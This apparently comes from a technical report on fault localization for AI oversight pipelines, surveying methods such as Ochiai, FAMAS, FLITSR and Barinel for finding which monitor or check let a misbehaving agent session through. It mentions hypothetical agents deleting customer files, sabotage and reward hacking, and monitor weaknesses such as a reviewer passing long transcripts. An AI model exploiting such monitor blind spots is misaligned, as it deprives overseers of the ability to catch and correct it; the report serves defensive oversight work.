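A language model can infer what probably went wrong from the code, the failing test and the error message, whereas a table of runs contains no information about what the code is supposed to do.

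Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion*, built LLM4FL, a system of three language-model agents. The first picks out suspicious methods, the second follows the calls between methods and ranks them, and the third criticises and revises the ranking. On 675 real faults from a newer version of Defects4J, its top-1 accuracy was 18.55% higher than that of AutoFL and 4.82% higher than that of SoapFL, both earlier systems based on language models. It also beat systems trained specifically to locate faults, and it cost about $0.05 per fault.

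LLM4FL still uses a spectrum formula. Large programs don't fit into the model's input, so the system sorts the methods by suspiciousness and splits them into groups. When Rafi and colleagues compared two ways of ordering the methods, top-1 accuracy differed by as much as 22%, even though the model eventually read every method in both cases.

The statistical method is therefore still useful as a first step because it takes little compute, but it is no longer the most accurate way to find a fault. Language models have improved a lot since this work, so their advantage in accuracy has probably grown. A model could similarly read a missed session, along with any reasons each check recorded for passing it, and suggest which check should have caught it. However, it might miss the same problems as the model that passed the session.

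### From thousands of lines to ten checks

In a program with thousands of statements, a random guess is almost never right, so a top-1 accuracy of 4% is far better than chance. In a pipeline with ten checks, a random guess is right 10% of the time, and with five checks it is right 20% of the time. Ochiai's 26% accuracy for methods would be only slightly better than guessing among five checks.

It takes a fair number of cases to show that a ranking method beats guessing. Suppose a company has five checks and 20 past incidents in which it eventually found the responsible one, though few companies will have that many. Guessing would get about 4 right, with a 9% chance of getting 7 or more and about a 3% chance of getting 8 or more. A ranking method would therefore have to get at least 8 right before luck became an unlikely explanation.

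The other measures also give odd results on short lists. Every ranking of five checks has a top-5 accuracy of 100%. A perfect ranking of five checks has an EXAM score of 20%, because one check is a fifth of the list. This looks far worse than the 4% Ochiai gets on real software.

The program in the Siemens suite most like a pipeline is tcas, which has only 20 blocks. In Abreu and colleagues' first study, Ochiai ranked its faulty block 7.9th on average and Tarantula 8.8th, compared with 10.5th for a random order. The study gave tied blocks the worst position in the tie, which makes the formulas look slightly worse in this comparison, but the result is still poor for a program with about 1,600 tests. The main reason was that other blocks always ran whenever the faulty one did, as also happens with checks that all examine every item.

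With so few components, the rule for ties can determine the measured accuracy. Suppose five checks all get the same score, so the ranking contains no information. If a tie counts as a success whenever the weak check shares first place, top-1 accuracy is 100%. Breaking ties at random gives 20%. Under Zou and colleagues' rule, every check has an expected rank of 3, which makes top-1 accuracy 0% but top-3 accuracy 100%. Reports of top-1 accuracy for a pipeline should therefore include the tie rule and the accuracy expected from guessing.

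A ranking also saves less work when the list is short. An engineer who tests ten checks in random order will find the weak one after 5.5 tests on average, so even a perfect ranking saves only 4.5 tests. If the checks are classifiers and the company already has a set of seeded items, an engineer can run all ten checks in an afternoon and compare their pass rates.

The order matters more when some checks take much longer to test than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the weak check is the team of human reviewers, who would take 40 hours to test, and a 25% chance that it is a classifier, which would take one hour. Testing the reviewers first and then, if they are fine, the classifier takes 40.5 hours on average. Starting with the classifier takes 31 hours on average, even though it is less likely to be responsible. The engineer should start with the check that has the highest probability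 of being responsible per hour of testing. Suspiciousness scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be used directly in this calculation, but when testing times differ this much, a rough guess at the probabilities is good enough.

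## How accurate the rankings are in systems of AI agents

Teams of AI agents resemble an oversight pipeline more than ordinary programs do. A team has a handful of components instead of thousands, and most are language models, which can respond differently to the same input. Since 2025, researchers have used suspiciousness scores to find which agent caused a team to fail at its task. They have also compared the scores with the simpler method of having another model read the log and pick out the agent responsible.

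### Replaying a failed task

A programmer usually has many other tests to compare with a failed one, but someone debugging an agent team may have only the log of a single failure. Ge and colleagues' method, FAMAS, provides more logs to compare by giving the team the same task 20 more times. Some of the reruns may succeed, and their logs show what the team does when it gets the task right.

The logs are in ordinary language, so the same action can appear in different words. FAMAS uses a language model to turn each step into a triple of the agent, its action, and the resulting state. The model then groups the triples that mean the same thing. FAMAS treats each group as a component in the spectrum and each run as a test.

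In one example, a team of AI agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3, it searched the web with a poor description and got the wrong results. It made much the same mistake at step 21. Failed reruns often included the poor search too, while successful reruns typically used a better search. A model that read the log instead blamed a step where an agent had tried to read a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

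To score each triple, FAMAS starts with Kulczynski2, the average of coverage and miss rate, and multiplies it by three other factors:

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

- K is Kulczynski2 with less weight on repetition. A run that contains the action *f* times counts as 0.9^(*f*−1) instead of 1.
- β is the action's share of everything that its agent did.
- γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appeared.
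- α rewards repetition in the original failed run. It is 1 + log *f*, where the base of the logarithm is 1/0.9.

With a base that small, α grows very fast, from 1 for an action that occurred once to 7.6 for an action that occurred twice. Suppose three runs failed and two succeeded, and a bad search occurred once in each failed run and never in a successful one. Every formula described earlier would rank this search first. Its K and α are both 1, and each of the other two factors can at most double the score, so its score can't exceed 4. Now suppose a harmless planning step occurred in all five runs, including twice in the original run. Its K is 0.80, so its score is at least 6.0, and FAMAS ranks it above the search. If the team had also repeated the bad search, as in the dragon example, the search would score at least 7.6. FAMAS is therefore best suited to failures in which an agent keeps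 making the same mistake.

### Results on Who&When

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs in which three human experts had agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive error. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the logs, which usually have about ten steps or fewer. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and are mostly longer. An answer counts as correct only if it ranks first without a tie.

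| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Model judge, whole log at once | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| Model judge, one step at a time | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Tarantula | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ochiai | 54.3% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% |

The model judge was GPT-4o, and in these two versions it also had the correct answer to the task. It found the responsible agent about as often as FAMAS did. The gap was 3 percentage points on 184 logs, which could easily be chance. Plain Ochiai did as well as FAMAS at finding the agent, which suggests that the reruns and the grouping matter more than the new formula.

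The formula made more difference for actions, where FAMAS got 54 right and Ochiai got 40. Of the 14 extra successes, 9 came from the 58 Magentic-One logs, where agents have more opportunity to repeat a mistake. Without the two adjustments for repetition, FAMAS got 43 right. Ge and colleagues tried other values in place of 0.9 on the same 184 logs, and 0.9 was among the best, so FAMAS's 29.3% accuracy on actions may be slightly too high.

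FAMAS also had an easier task than the judge in the comparison on actions. The judge had to name the exact step, while FAMAS had to name the right triple, which can cover several steps if the agent repeated itself. A developer who learns that a bad search was responsible may still not know whether step 3 or step 21 made the run fail.

FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, ranging from 38 minutes for the automatically generated teams to 248 for Magentic-One. Rerunning the task and processing the logs took almost all of this time, while computing the scores took less than a minute. FAMAS did nearly as well with 5 reruns as with 20, finding the right action in 46 cases on average instead of 54, and the right agent in about 100 instead of 106.

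### Why Tarantula did worse than guessing

Ge and colleagues attribute Tarantula's poor result mainly to tasks on which no run succeeded. Tarantula's formula uses the share of successful runs that contained an action, which is undefined when no run succeeded. If the program treats it as zero, every action gets a score of 1. Ochiai can still rank actions on these tasks by how many of the failed runs contained them.

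This can't be the whole explanation, because Tarantula found the right action in 2.2% of cases, far below the 14.4% for random choice. A formula that gave no information would do about as well as random choice if the program broke ties at random. The rule against ties is the likely reason for Tarantula's low result. Tarantula gives a score of exactly 1 to any action that appears in at least one failed run and in no successful run, however many failed runs contain it. A failed log may well have several such actions, all tied for first place, and the case then counts as wrong even if the responsible action is among them.

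This explanation is an inference from the formula, as Ge and colleagues don't report how many ties there were. If it is right, breaking the ties at random should raise Tarantula's accuracy to at least about the level of random choice. Until someone tests this, the 2.7% and 2.2% are poor evidence about Tarantula itself. Ties could also distort the results of a test on an oversight pipeline, where they are even more likely.

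### Three student projects

Three students at Delft University of Technology tried other ways of applying the method in their June 2026 bachelor's theses. The studies are small, and all three used a language model to determine the right answer.

Nguyen ranked whole roles instead of individual actions, using 20 runs of HyperAgent, a ten-role system that fixes software bugs, on each of five tasks. Weighting each role by the number of messages it sent was meant to break the ties described earlier, but it hardly separated the roles. The weights level off quickly, so ten messages count for little more than five. On one task, the top four roles had Ochiai scores between 0.72 and 0.74.

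The most accurate method counted only messages that resembled the final code. Its top-1 accuracy was 60%, or three of five tasks. Random guessing among ten roles would get three or more right less than 1% of the time. But all three successes were on tasks from one software project, Django, and a rule that always named one commonly blamed role might have done as well. Top-3 accuracy was 0%, but this measure was unusually strict because the top three roles had to be exactly the same as the judge's.

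More runs did not reliably improve accuracy. When Nguyen counted all messages, Ochiai found the right role on two tasks with 10 or 15 runs per task, but on only one with 20. That difference of one task could be due to chance or to the judge, which was the same model that had played all the roles.

In *Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?*, Schouwenaars (2026) added timing to the spectrum, using 342 HyperAgent runs on three tasks. Each entry combined a role, a type of action and the part of the run where it occurred. The best version divided every run into 39 equal parts. Its top-ranked combination of role and action accounted for 27.8% of the faults, compared with 1.4% without timing and 2.9% for a random ranking. The faults were spread over many combinations, so no single guess could have scored more than 31.9%.

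Timing helped because the planner's instructions tended to go wrong at the very beginning or end of a run. The planner either never made a good plan or declared the task finished too early. Dividing the run into small parts separated these instructions from the harmless ones in between. Dividing the run did not help with another common fault, errors in using the editing tool, because agents used that tool throughout the run.

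The 27.8% is probably too high for new tasks. Schouwenaars chose 39 parts because that number did best on the same three tasks, and the other three ways of dividing up the runs scored between 0% and 10%. The best version's advantage also shrank when it could make ten guesses. It found 52.8% of the faults, the version without timing found 34.5%, and the maximum possible was 91.4%.

Duminică's (2026) thesis, *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives each event in a log one of eight labels, such as "plan", "act" or "verification failed", then scores and ranks every sequence of up to five labels. For MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software, the top sequence of four was a request, a plan, an action and a failed verification. This sequence appeared in 98 failed runs, and the judge decided that it contained the original mistake in 67 of them (68%), compared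 with 15% for sequences chosen at random from the same runs.

The random sequences may have been too easy to beat. The top-ranked sequence usually covers the team's first attempt at the task, where the original mistake is likely to be. A better comparison would be with the first four events of each run, which anyone could read without computing a score.

### Pipelines of neural networks

The components in *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) are neural networks that each do one job, so they resemble probes and classifiers more than agents do. In one of the systems, which inspects railway lines, an object detector finds signs and signals in an image and passes some of them to five smaller classifiers that read the details.

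SETA doesn't require the right answers. It distorts an image, for example by adding fog or blur, and compares each network's output with its output on the original. A network deviates if the two outputs differ too much, and the pipeline fails if any network deviates. A network's score is the share of pipeline failures in which it deviated. In the railway system, the detector scored highest under all ten distortions that Chowdhury and D'Souza list.

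The pipeline's outcome adds hardly anything to this ranking. The pipeline fails by definition whenever a network deviates, so a network's score is its own rate of deviation divided by the pipeline's rate of failure, which is the same for every network. The algorithm also adds to a network's score when that network runs on only one version of the image. Ranking networks by how often they deviate would still give nearly the same order. Similarly, ranking the checks in an oversight pipeline by pass rate often makes a suspiciousness score unnecessary.

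Chowdhury and D'Souza checked the method on three image classifiers whose real accuracy they could measure:

| Classifier | Accuracy estimated by SETA | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| VGG16 | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| Custom network | 81.3% | 80.0% |

Chowdhury and D'Souza conclude that SETA identifies the custom network as the worst classifier, but VGG16 was slightly worse. SETA's estimates were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points too high, so they can't separate two classifiers that differ by 0.2 points, though they might still reveal a much weaker one. Chowdhury and D'Souza also acknowledge that the scores show correlation, not cause.

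A company could use the same idea on a known-bad item by rewording it and seeing whether a check changes its verdict. This would reveal a check that is too sensitive to wording, but not one that passes every version, because its verdict never changes.

### Asking a model who was responsible

Model judges have improved since the GPT-4o results in the table above. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares newer judges with FAMAS on the same 184 logs. It also introduces DuoTrace, a filter that learns from successful runs what normal steps look like, then selects the 20% of steps in a failed run that look least normal. The judge reads only these steps and those directly connected to them.

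| Method | Right agent | Right step, all logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 with DuoTrace | 62.5% | 29.9% | 22.4% |
| CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% | 20.7% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% | 31.0% |

CORRECT, an earlier system built around a model judge, was more accurate overall than FAMAS even without the filter. The filter raised CORRECT's accuracy by about 8 to 10 percentage points and GPT-5's by even more. As with the methods for ordinary software, the best results came from using statistics to decide what the model should read.

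FAMAS still has the highest figure for steps in the Magentic-One logs, but counting a whole triple as one answer helps it most there. Its figures are also identical to those Ge and colleagues published, so Zhang and colleagues may have copied them without rerunning FAMAS.

In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a different method, AgentLocate. One model names an agent and a step, and three others review the answer and vote on it. The reviews then become training data for the first model. With a small model as the judge, AgentLocate found the right agent in 69% of cases and the right step in 38%. The test set came from automatically generated teams and, judging by the percentages, contained only 42 logs, so the true accuracy for agents could plausibly be from 54% to 81%. Xia and colleagues did not test FAMAS, and they trained their judge on other logs from Who&When,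 so it isn't clear which method is better.

The logs in Who&When leave out what each agent was given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably, so they created TraceElephant, a separate benchmark of 220 failures. Its logs include each agent's inputs and instructions, and a developer can rerun the system.

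The inputs and instructions made a large difference. With only the agents' outputs, a judge that could look things up in the log found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full logs, it found the right agent in 66% and the right step in 30%. When it could rerun the system from a suspect step, with a prompt to avoid the suspected mistake, it found the right step in 33%. These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for Who&When, because the failures are different and Chen and colleagues used their own rule for assigning responsibility.

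FAMAS has no result on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other recent methods but couldn't match the published figures, and they report that none of the four had runnable public code. The evidence for FAMAS therefore comes from one team's results on one benchmark.

Oversight pipelines need full logs too. If a log includes what a model reviewer received, investigators can tell whether the reviewer misjudged the session or never saw the incriminating part because the tool that shortens transcripts had cut it out.

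### From failed tasks to missed items

These studies test methods for finding the agent that caused a task to fail, whereas an oversight team wants to find the check that missed a problem. If an agent deletes a customer's files and three checks pass the session, a method that identified the agent would be correct by the standards of most of this research, but its answer would contain no information about the checks. The 57.6% for FAMAS therefore does not estimate how often it would find a weak check.

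TraceElephant comes closest to addressing which check failed. It assigns responsibility by duty, so when an agent makes a mistake that a later agent was supposed to catch, the later agent is responsible if it misses it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through, the verifier is labeled responsible. However, the overall accuracy figures combine these cases with ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how well any method finds a verifier that missed something.

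Some evidence suggests that verifiers are especially hard to judge. Xia and colleagues found that, in automatically generated teams, the verification expert was among the agents that methods most often got wrong. They suggest that this happens because verifiers work late in the run, when earlier mistakes first become visible, and judges confuse where a problem appears with where it began. An investigation of a missed item could go wrong in the same way. The person who closed the case is easy to find in the log and may be blamed for a summary that was already misleading when it reached them.

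The spectrum should also record what a verifier decided, not only that it ran. In Duminică's top sequence for MetaGPT, the verifier had correctly rejected the work, and the team failed anyway. In ChatDev, another team that writes software, one of the top three sequences began with a verifier approving the work, in runs that later tended to fail. Duminică interprets this as a sign of incomplete or incorrect verification. Labels that recorded only that a verifier ran would not have distinguished these two cases.

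Replaying is probably the most useful idea to borrow from FAMAS, but a company should rerun the checks rather than the agent, which might act differently the next time or cause more harm. The recorded session stays the same, so the company can give it to a model reviewer 20 times and count the flags. If the reviewer flags it 12 times, the original miss was partly bad luck, and running the reviewer twice on each session might be enough to fix the problem. If the reviewer never flags it, the reviewer's chance of catching that session is probably below 14%, and running it again won't help much. A probe that always gives the same score for the same input needs only one run.

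## When several checks are weak at once

A company that examines its pipeline will often find more than one weak check. In an escalation chain or a routed pipeline, each weak check can cause misses by itself, so the list of misses mixes several causes. (Misses that need two checks to fail together are a separate problem.) Most of the theory behind the ranking formulas assumes a single fault, but several faults can interfere with one another in the record.

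### How one weak check hides another

Callaghan and Fischer (2023), in *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction*, define *masking* as an interaction between faults that makes one of them harder to locate. In an escalation chain, masking starts before anyone computes a score, because when a check drops an item, there is no record of what the later checks would have done with it.

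In the earlier chain, A drops 400 of 1,000 known-bad items, B drops 120 of the remaining 600, and C drops 24. If engineers made A perfect, all 1,000 items would reach B. B would then drop 200, and C would drop 40.

B's measured pass rate is 20% both before and after the repair only because the checks in this example err independently. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are obvious and half are subtle, and A passes 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones, still 400 in total. B would pass 4% of all the obvious items and 36% of all the subtle ones, or 20% overall. But B receives 450 obvious items and only 150 subtle ones, so it passes 72 out of 600, and its measured pass rate is 12%. B's full weakness would not show until someone repaired A.

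Masking also happens in the scores. Suppose a pipeline has four checks, W, X, Y and Z, and three routes. It stops an item only if every check on the item's route flags it. W and Y are weak, while X and Z flag every bad item that reaches them.

| Route | Known-bad items | Missed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| X and Z | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Y and Z | 20 | 6 | 14 |

If a check counts as "active" when it is on an item's route, the Ochiai scores are 0.79 for W, 0.65 for X, 0.22 for Y and 0.16 for Z. X ranks second only because it shares a route with W. Although 30% of the items on Y's route got through, Y ranks third because those items make up only 6 of the 36 misses. Y would rank first without W's misses.

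A log of every check's verdicts would solve this problem by showing that W dropped 30 items and Y dropped 6. However, some logs record only routes and outcomes.

*Debugging the Undebuggable* (Al-Bataineh, 2025) describes another way faults interact, called *cascading*, where one fault causes the program to run a second fault that would otherwise have stayed dormant. In a pipeline, a faulty routing rule might send sessions in French to a check that reads only English. The check would look weak even though the fault to repair is in the routing rule.

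### How much faults interfere in software

Estimates of how often faults interfere vary widely. De Souza and colleagues report that Debroy and Wong found interference in 67% of the programs they assessed. Some faults hid the effects of others, and some helped others cause visible failures. But *An insight of double-faults interactions in program*, which injected faults into the Siemens programs, puts the probability that two faults interfere at less than 1%.

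The gap exists partly because the 67% refers to programs and the 1% to pairs of faults. A program with 17 faults contains 136 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of interfering, about 75% of such programs would contain at least one interfering pair. With six faults, the figure would be 14%, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

In *How Significant is the Effect of Fault Interactions on Coverage-Based Fault Localizations?*, Xue and Namin (2013) studied object-oriented programs and found that interference occurs, but called its effect on fault localization "negligible". De Souza and colleagues' summary of the study makes the effect sound larger. They report that interference made Ochiai up to 20% less effective, though results improved in about 30% of cases. Both descriptions could be accurate if the gains and losses roughly cancel out, since the average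 effect could then be small even with large errors in individual cases.

DiGiuseppe and Jones (2014) studied multiple faults in much more detail in *Fault density, fault types, and spectra-based fault localization*. They used six C programs of 509 to 14,273 lines, each with at least 20 available faults, some of them artificial. They started with one random fault and added others one at a time until there were 17. Repeating this with different faults produced 72,017 versions, and they used Ochiai to rank the code in each one.

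A programmer must read about 4% of the code to reach the first fault on the list in a typical version with one fault, and about 6% in one with 17. The remaining faults were much harder to find. In Sed, a text-editing program, finding the fourth-easiest of 17 faults took more than five times as much reading as finding the easiest.

DiGiuseppe and Jones counted interference as substantial when adding a fault made an existing one at least ten times as hard to find. This happened in over 80% of the versions with six or more faults, and in all of those with 15 or more. It was hard to predict whether a new fault would make existing ones harder or easier to find. In one series of versions of Gzip, a compression program, adding an eighth fault moved two existing faults from about 10% of the way down the list to more than 20%, and two others up from about 30% to near 5%. DiGiuseppe and Jones sorted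 the faults by type under four published schemes, but fault type didn't predict which faults would interfere under any of them.

Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from researchers measuring different things. As the number of faults grows, a ranking remains fairly good at leading a programmer to some fault, but it gets much worse at finding all of them, or one chosen in advance. Callaghan and Fischer found that with the Ochiai formula, a programmer would read an average of 19.7 correct methods before finding the only fault in a program, but 6.7 before finding the first of 32. To reach the median fault, the programmer would read 64.7 correct methods when there were four faults and 104.1 when there were 32.

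When a pipeline has only a few checks, finding one weak check may mean very little. If three of five checks are weak, a random guess will name a weak one 60% of the time, but a random ranking will put all three in the top three places only 10% of the time. A test of a ranking method on such a pipeline should therefore report how many of the weak checks the method found, as well as whether its top suspect was weak.

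### Fixing one check and ranking again

DiGiuseppe and Jones recommend fixing the top suspect, rerunning the tests and recomputing the ranking. In the routed example, a perfect repair to W would leave only Y's 6 misses, and Y would then rank first with a score of 0.55. If X comes after W, the repair would also provide new observations, because the items that W used to drop would now reach X.

This can be slow if each repair takes weeks. Callaghan and Fischer object that developers choose which bugs to fix for other reasons, such as how much harm a bug does and who is available to fix it. An oversight team has similar constraints. It may be able to change a classifier's threshold today, but hiring more human reviewers could take months. (With seeded items, engineers can avoid the wait by running every check on every item.)

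A successful repair can also appear to make things worse. Al-Bataineh warns that automated repair tools may reject a correct fix because it exposes a hidden fault that makes other tests fail. In the chain, B drops 120 items before the repair to A and 200 afterwards, so a team that watched only B might conclude that the repair had damaged it. But the repair worked, since the pipeline's total misses fell from 544 to 240.

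De Souza and colleagues cite a study of 72 open-source projects in which 82.5% of bug-fixing changes addressed a single fault. This is some evidence that simple methods are good enough in practice, but de Souza and colleagues point out that the code may have contained other faults that nobody knew about.

### Grouping the misses by likely cause

A company with several repair teams can sort the misses into groups that seem to share a cause, so that the teams can work in parallel. Each team then ranks the checks using one group of misses and all the stopped items. In the routed example, the 30 misses from the route with W and X would form one group, and the 6 from the route with Y and Z would form another. W would rank first for the first group, and Y would rank first for the second.

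The company doesn't yet know the causes of the misses, so it has to group the misses by something else. Grouping by route works well in this example because each route has only one weak check. Grouping by type of misbehaviour could work badly. Suppose a model reviewer tends to pass any very long transcript. Its misses might include data theft, sabotage and reward hacking, and three teams could all end up retraining the same reviewer.

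According to De Souza and colleagues, Högerle and colleagues call this problem a *bug race* and argue that perfectly separated groups are infeasible. If the groups can share components, the same fault may turn up in several groups. If the groups share tests instead, some groups may contain no faulty component, and a team could spend weeks searching one of them for a weakness.

One alternative is to group the misses and identify the checks likely to be responsible at the same time. A team that included Liblit, Naik and Aiken developed a method that uses repeated rounds of voting to match program runs with the conditions in the code that best predict their failures. They report that it located bugs in several real programs. In a pipeline, the groups would change as evidence builds up that two kinds of miss have the same cause.

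### Setting aside the misses already explained

DiGiuseppe and Jones give an example of five lines of code with two faults. Two tests pass and two fail. Each failure is caused by a different fault, and all five lines get the same Ochiai score. If a programmer leaves out one of the failing tests, the fault behind the other one gets the highest score.

FLITSR, the method that Callaghan and Fischer introduced, does this systematically:

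1. It ranks the components with an ordinary formula and records the top one as a suspect.
2. It sets aside every failing test in which that suspect ran, keeps all the successful tests, and ranks the components again.
3. It repeats these steps until no failing tests remain.
4. It goes back through the suspects, from last to first, and discards any suspect whose failing tests are all covered by suspects it has already kept.
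5. It puts the remaining suspects at the top of the final list, in the order in which it found them.

In the routed example, FLITSR picks W first and sets aside its 30 misses. Y then has the highest score, 0.55, and setting aside its 6 misses leaves none. Neither suspect covers the other's misses, so FLITSR keeps both. The final order is W, Y, X, Z, which puts the two weak checks at the top without anyone having repaired either.

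The fourth step matters when a sound component ranks first. In one of Callaghan and Fischer's examples, a program has three faults, and Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar all give the top score to the same correct line. A fault in an earlier line makes the program run the correct line when it shouldn't, so the correct line runs only in failing tests. FLITSR also picks the correct line first, but discards it after picking that earlier line, which ran in all the same failing tests and one more. A programmer would read an average of 6.5 correct lines before reaching the last fault with Ochiai alone, and 0.5 with FLITSR.

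FLITSR can stop too early if one component runs whenever several others do. Suppose every item goes through an intake filter. If the filter ranks first among the suspects, FLITSR sets aside all the remaining misses, including those that other checks caused. To address this, a version called FLITSR\* removes the suspects it has found and repeats the process with the other components. It ranks suspects from later rounds below those from earlier ones.

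Callaghan and Fischer tested the method on 75,000 versions of 15 Java projects, with up to 32 artificial faults in each version. The table gives the average number of correct methods that a programmer would read before reaching the first fault and the median fault:

| Faults | First fault, Ochiai | First fault, FLITSR\* with Ochiai | Median fault, Ochiai | Median fault, FLITSR\* with Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
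| 1 | 19.7 | 19.9 | – | – |
| 4 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 64.7 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 89.5 | 37.4 |
| 32 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 104.1 | 48.5 |

FLITSR\* makes almost no difference when there is one fault, but when there are four or more, it at least halves the reading needed to reach the median fault. The median fault is still a long way down the list.

The results were less consistent on 326 versions of five Defects4J projects that each contained several real faults. In the Math project, Ochiai ranked a faulty method first 56% of the time, and basic FLITSR did so 77% of the time. In Lang, the rates were 45% and 60%. In Closure, both almost never ranked a faulty method first. In Time, FLITSR doubled the number of correct methods to read before reaching the first fault, from 2.5 to 5.1. But FLITSR\* cut the number of methods to read before reaching the median fault from 255 to 19.

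A pipeline adds two difficulties. First, setting aside W's misses is different from repairing W. If W is the first check on its route, the 30 items it dropped never reached X, so no recalculation can show whether X would have passed them. Second, FLITSR needs items that took different routes, because otherwise the checks tie.

### Comparing sets of suspects

FLITSR produces one explanation at a time, but several may fit the same misses. Suppose a pipeline has three new checks, A, B and C, and stops an item only if every check on its route flags it. The pipeline has missed one item on a route with A and B, and another on a route with B and C. It has also stopped three known-bad items on a route with B alone. B could have caused both misses, or A could have caused the first and C the second.

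A *hitting set* is a set of components that includes at least one component from every miss. It is *minimal* if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets here are {B} and {A, C}. *Spectrum-based multiple fault localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and Van Gemund, 2009) introduced Barinel, a method that uses such sets as candidate explanations and calculates how probable each one is. Barinel combines data from the spectrum with reasoning about sets from model-based diagnosis. It also allows for a faulty component that works correctly some of the time, as a weak check does.

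Suppose we assign each check a 1% chance of being weak before looking at the record. The probability that only B is weak is then 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.0098. If a weak B flags a bad item with probability *h*, the probability of the three catches and two misses is *h*³(1 − *h*)². Barinel uses the value of *h* that makes the record most probable, 3/5, which gives about 0.0346.

The probability that only A and C are weak is 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.0001. A and C were each on the route of one item, and the pipeline missed both items. This explanation therefore fits best if A and C pass every bad item, which makes the two misses certain. B is sound under this explanation, so the three catches are also certain and the record has a probability of 1.

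Multiplying the two numbers for each explanation gives about 0.00034 for {B} and 0.0001 for {A, C}. Scaling these products to add up to 1 gives {B} a probability of about 0.77.

If B had stopped eight items by itself instead of three, the best value of *h* would be 8/10, and the chance of B's record would fall to about 0.0067. The pair {A, C} would then be the most probable explanation, at about 0.60. Each additional item B stops by itself makes it less plausible that B caused both misses, and the pair becomes more probable than B once that total reaches seven.

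FLITSR with Ochiai would choose A and C after only three catches, because each scores 0.71 and B scores 0.63. With Op2, it would choose B. Neither version accounts for how unlikely it is that two checks are weak, so the choice of formula determines the answer.

Barinel takes this into account, but its answer depends on the starting probability. A starting probability of 1% is reasonable for a line of code, since most lines are correct, but it may be far too low for a check in a pipeline. At 10%, {A, C} would lead with a probability of about 0.76 after only three catches. Barinel also somewhat favours larger sets because it uses the best-fitting rates, and {A, C} has two rates to adjust, with only one item to fit with each. Averaging over all possible rates instead, with the original 1%, would give {B} a probability of 0.87 after three catches and {A, C} 0.56 after eight.

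The calculation assumes that checks become weak independently. This is doubtful if A and C are built on the same language model. If they tend to be weak together, the calculation should start with a higher probability that both are weak.

The method also assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose someone mislabels a harmless item as a miss, and the only check on its route was a fourth check, D. Every hitting set must then include D, however good D is. A correctly labelled miss can have the same effect, because the method assumes that a sound check never passes a bad item, whatever pass rate its designers accepted. If the method allowed sound checks to pass a small share of bad items, neither case would automatically put D in every hitting set, but the company would have to estimate that share.

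The experimental evidence on Barinel is mixed. In tests on artificial data and real programs, Abreu and colleagues found that it usually did better than existing spectrum-based techniques and needed only slightly more computation. But in Callaghan and Fischer's comparison, a programmer using Barinel would read an average of 629 correct methods before finding a single fault. The projects averaged about 700 methods, so a programmer reading them in random order would read only about 350. The result looks more like a list sorted in the wrong order than a weak technique, so it is poor evidence against Barinel.

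Finding all the minimal sets can take too long in a large program. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the problem grows. To save time, Abreu and van Gemund's Staccato algorithm, presented in *A Low-Cost Approximate Minimal Hitting Set Algorithm*, guides its search with a formula from statistical fault localization and produces an approximate list. Tools that reason from a program's source code can also return unhelpful sets. According to *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), an earlier tool, SNIPER, produces many redundant sets, and another, BugAssist, can fail to return a minimal set that is sufficient to repair the program.

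Computation is much less of a problem for a pipeline. Ten checks form only 1,023 possible sets, which a computer can score almost instantly. If the company also counts prompt versions and routing branches, it might have 40 components, which form more than a trillion sets. But only 10,700 of those have three members or fewer, which is few enough to score them all, not just the minimal ones. In the example, {A, B} isn't minimal because B alone explains both misses. But A and B may both be weak, and a company that lists only minimal sets would never consider that possibility.

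## When checks miss the same items

A *joint miss* is a miss that occurs only because two or more checks pass the same item. Every miss in an any-flag pipeline is a joint miss, so the number of misses depends on both how common the checks' errors are and how much they overlap.

Suppose two checks examine 1,000 known-bad items, and each passes 10% of them. If the checks err independently, they will both pass about 10 items. If they tend to be wrong about the same items, the overlap is larger. For two checks with the same pass rate *p*:

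chance that both pass an item = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The correlation *r* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checks always pass the same items. Even with *r* at 0.3, the chance that both checks pass an item is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, so the pipeline misses 37 items instead of 10. Once one check has passed an item, the other passes it 37% of the time instead of 10%.

Each check still passes 100 items, so the 27 extra misses don't change its pass rate. They raise both checks' suspiciousness scores by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking either. The fault is usually in something the checks share, such as a base model, training data, instructions or the evidence they read, so scores for individual checks can't identify it.

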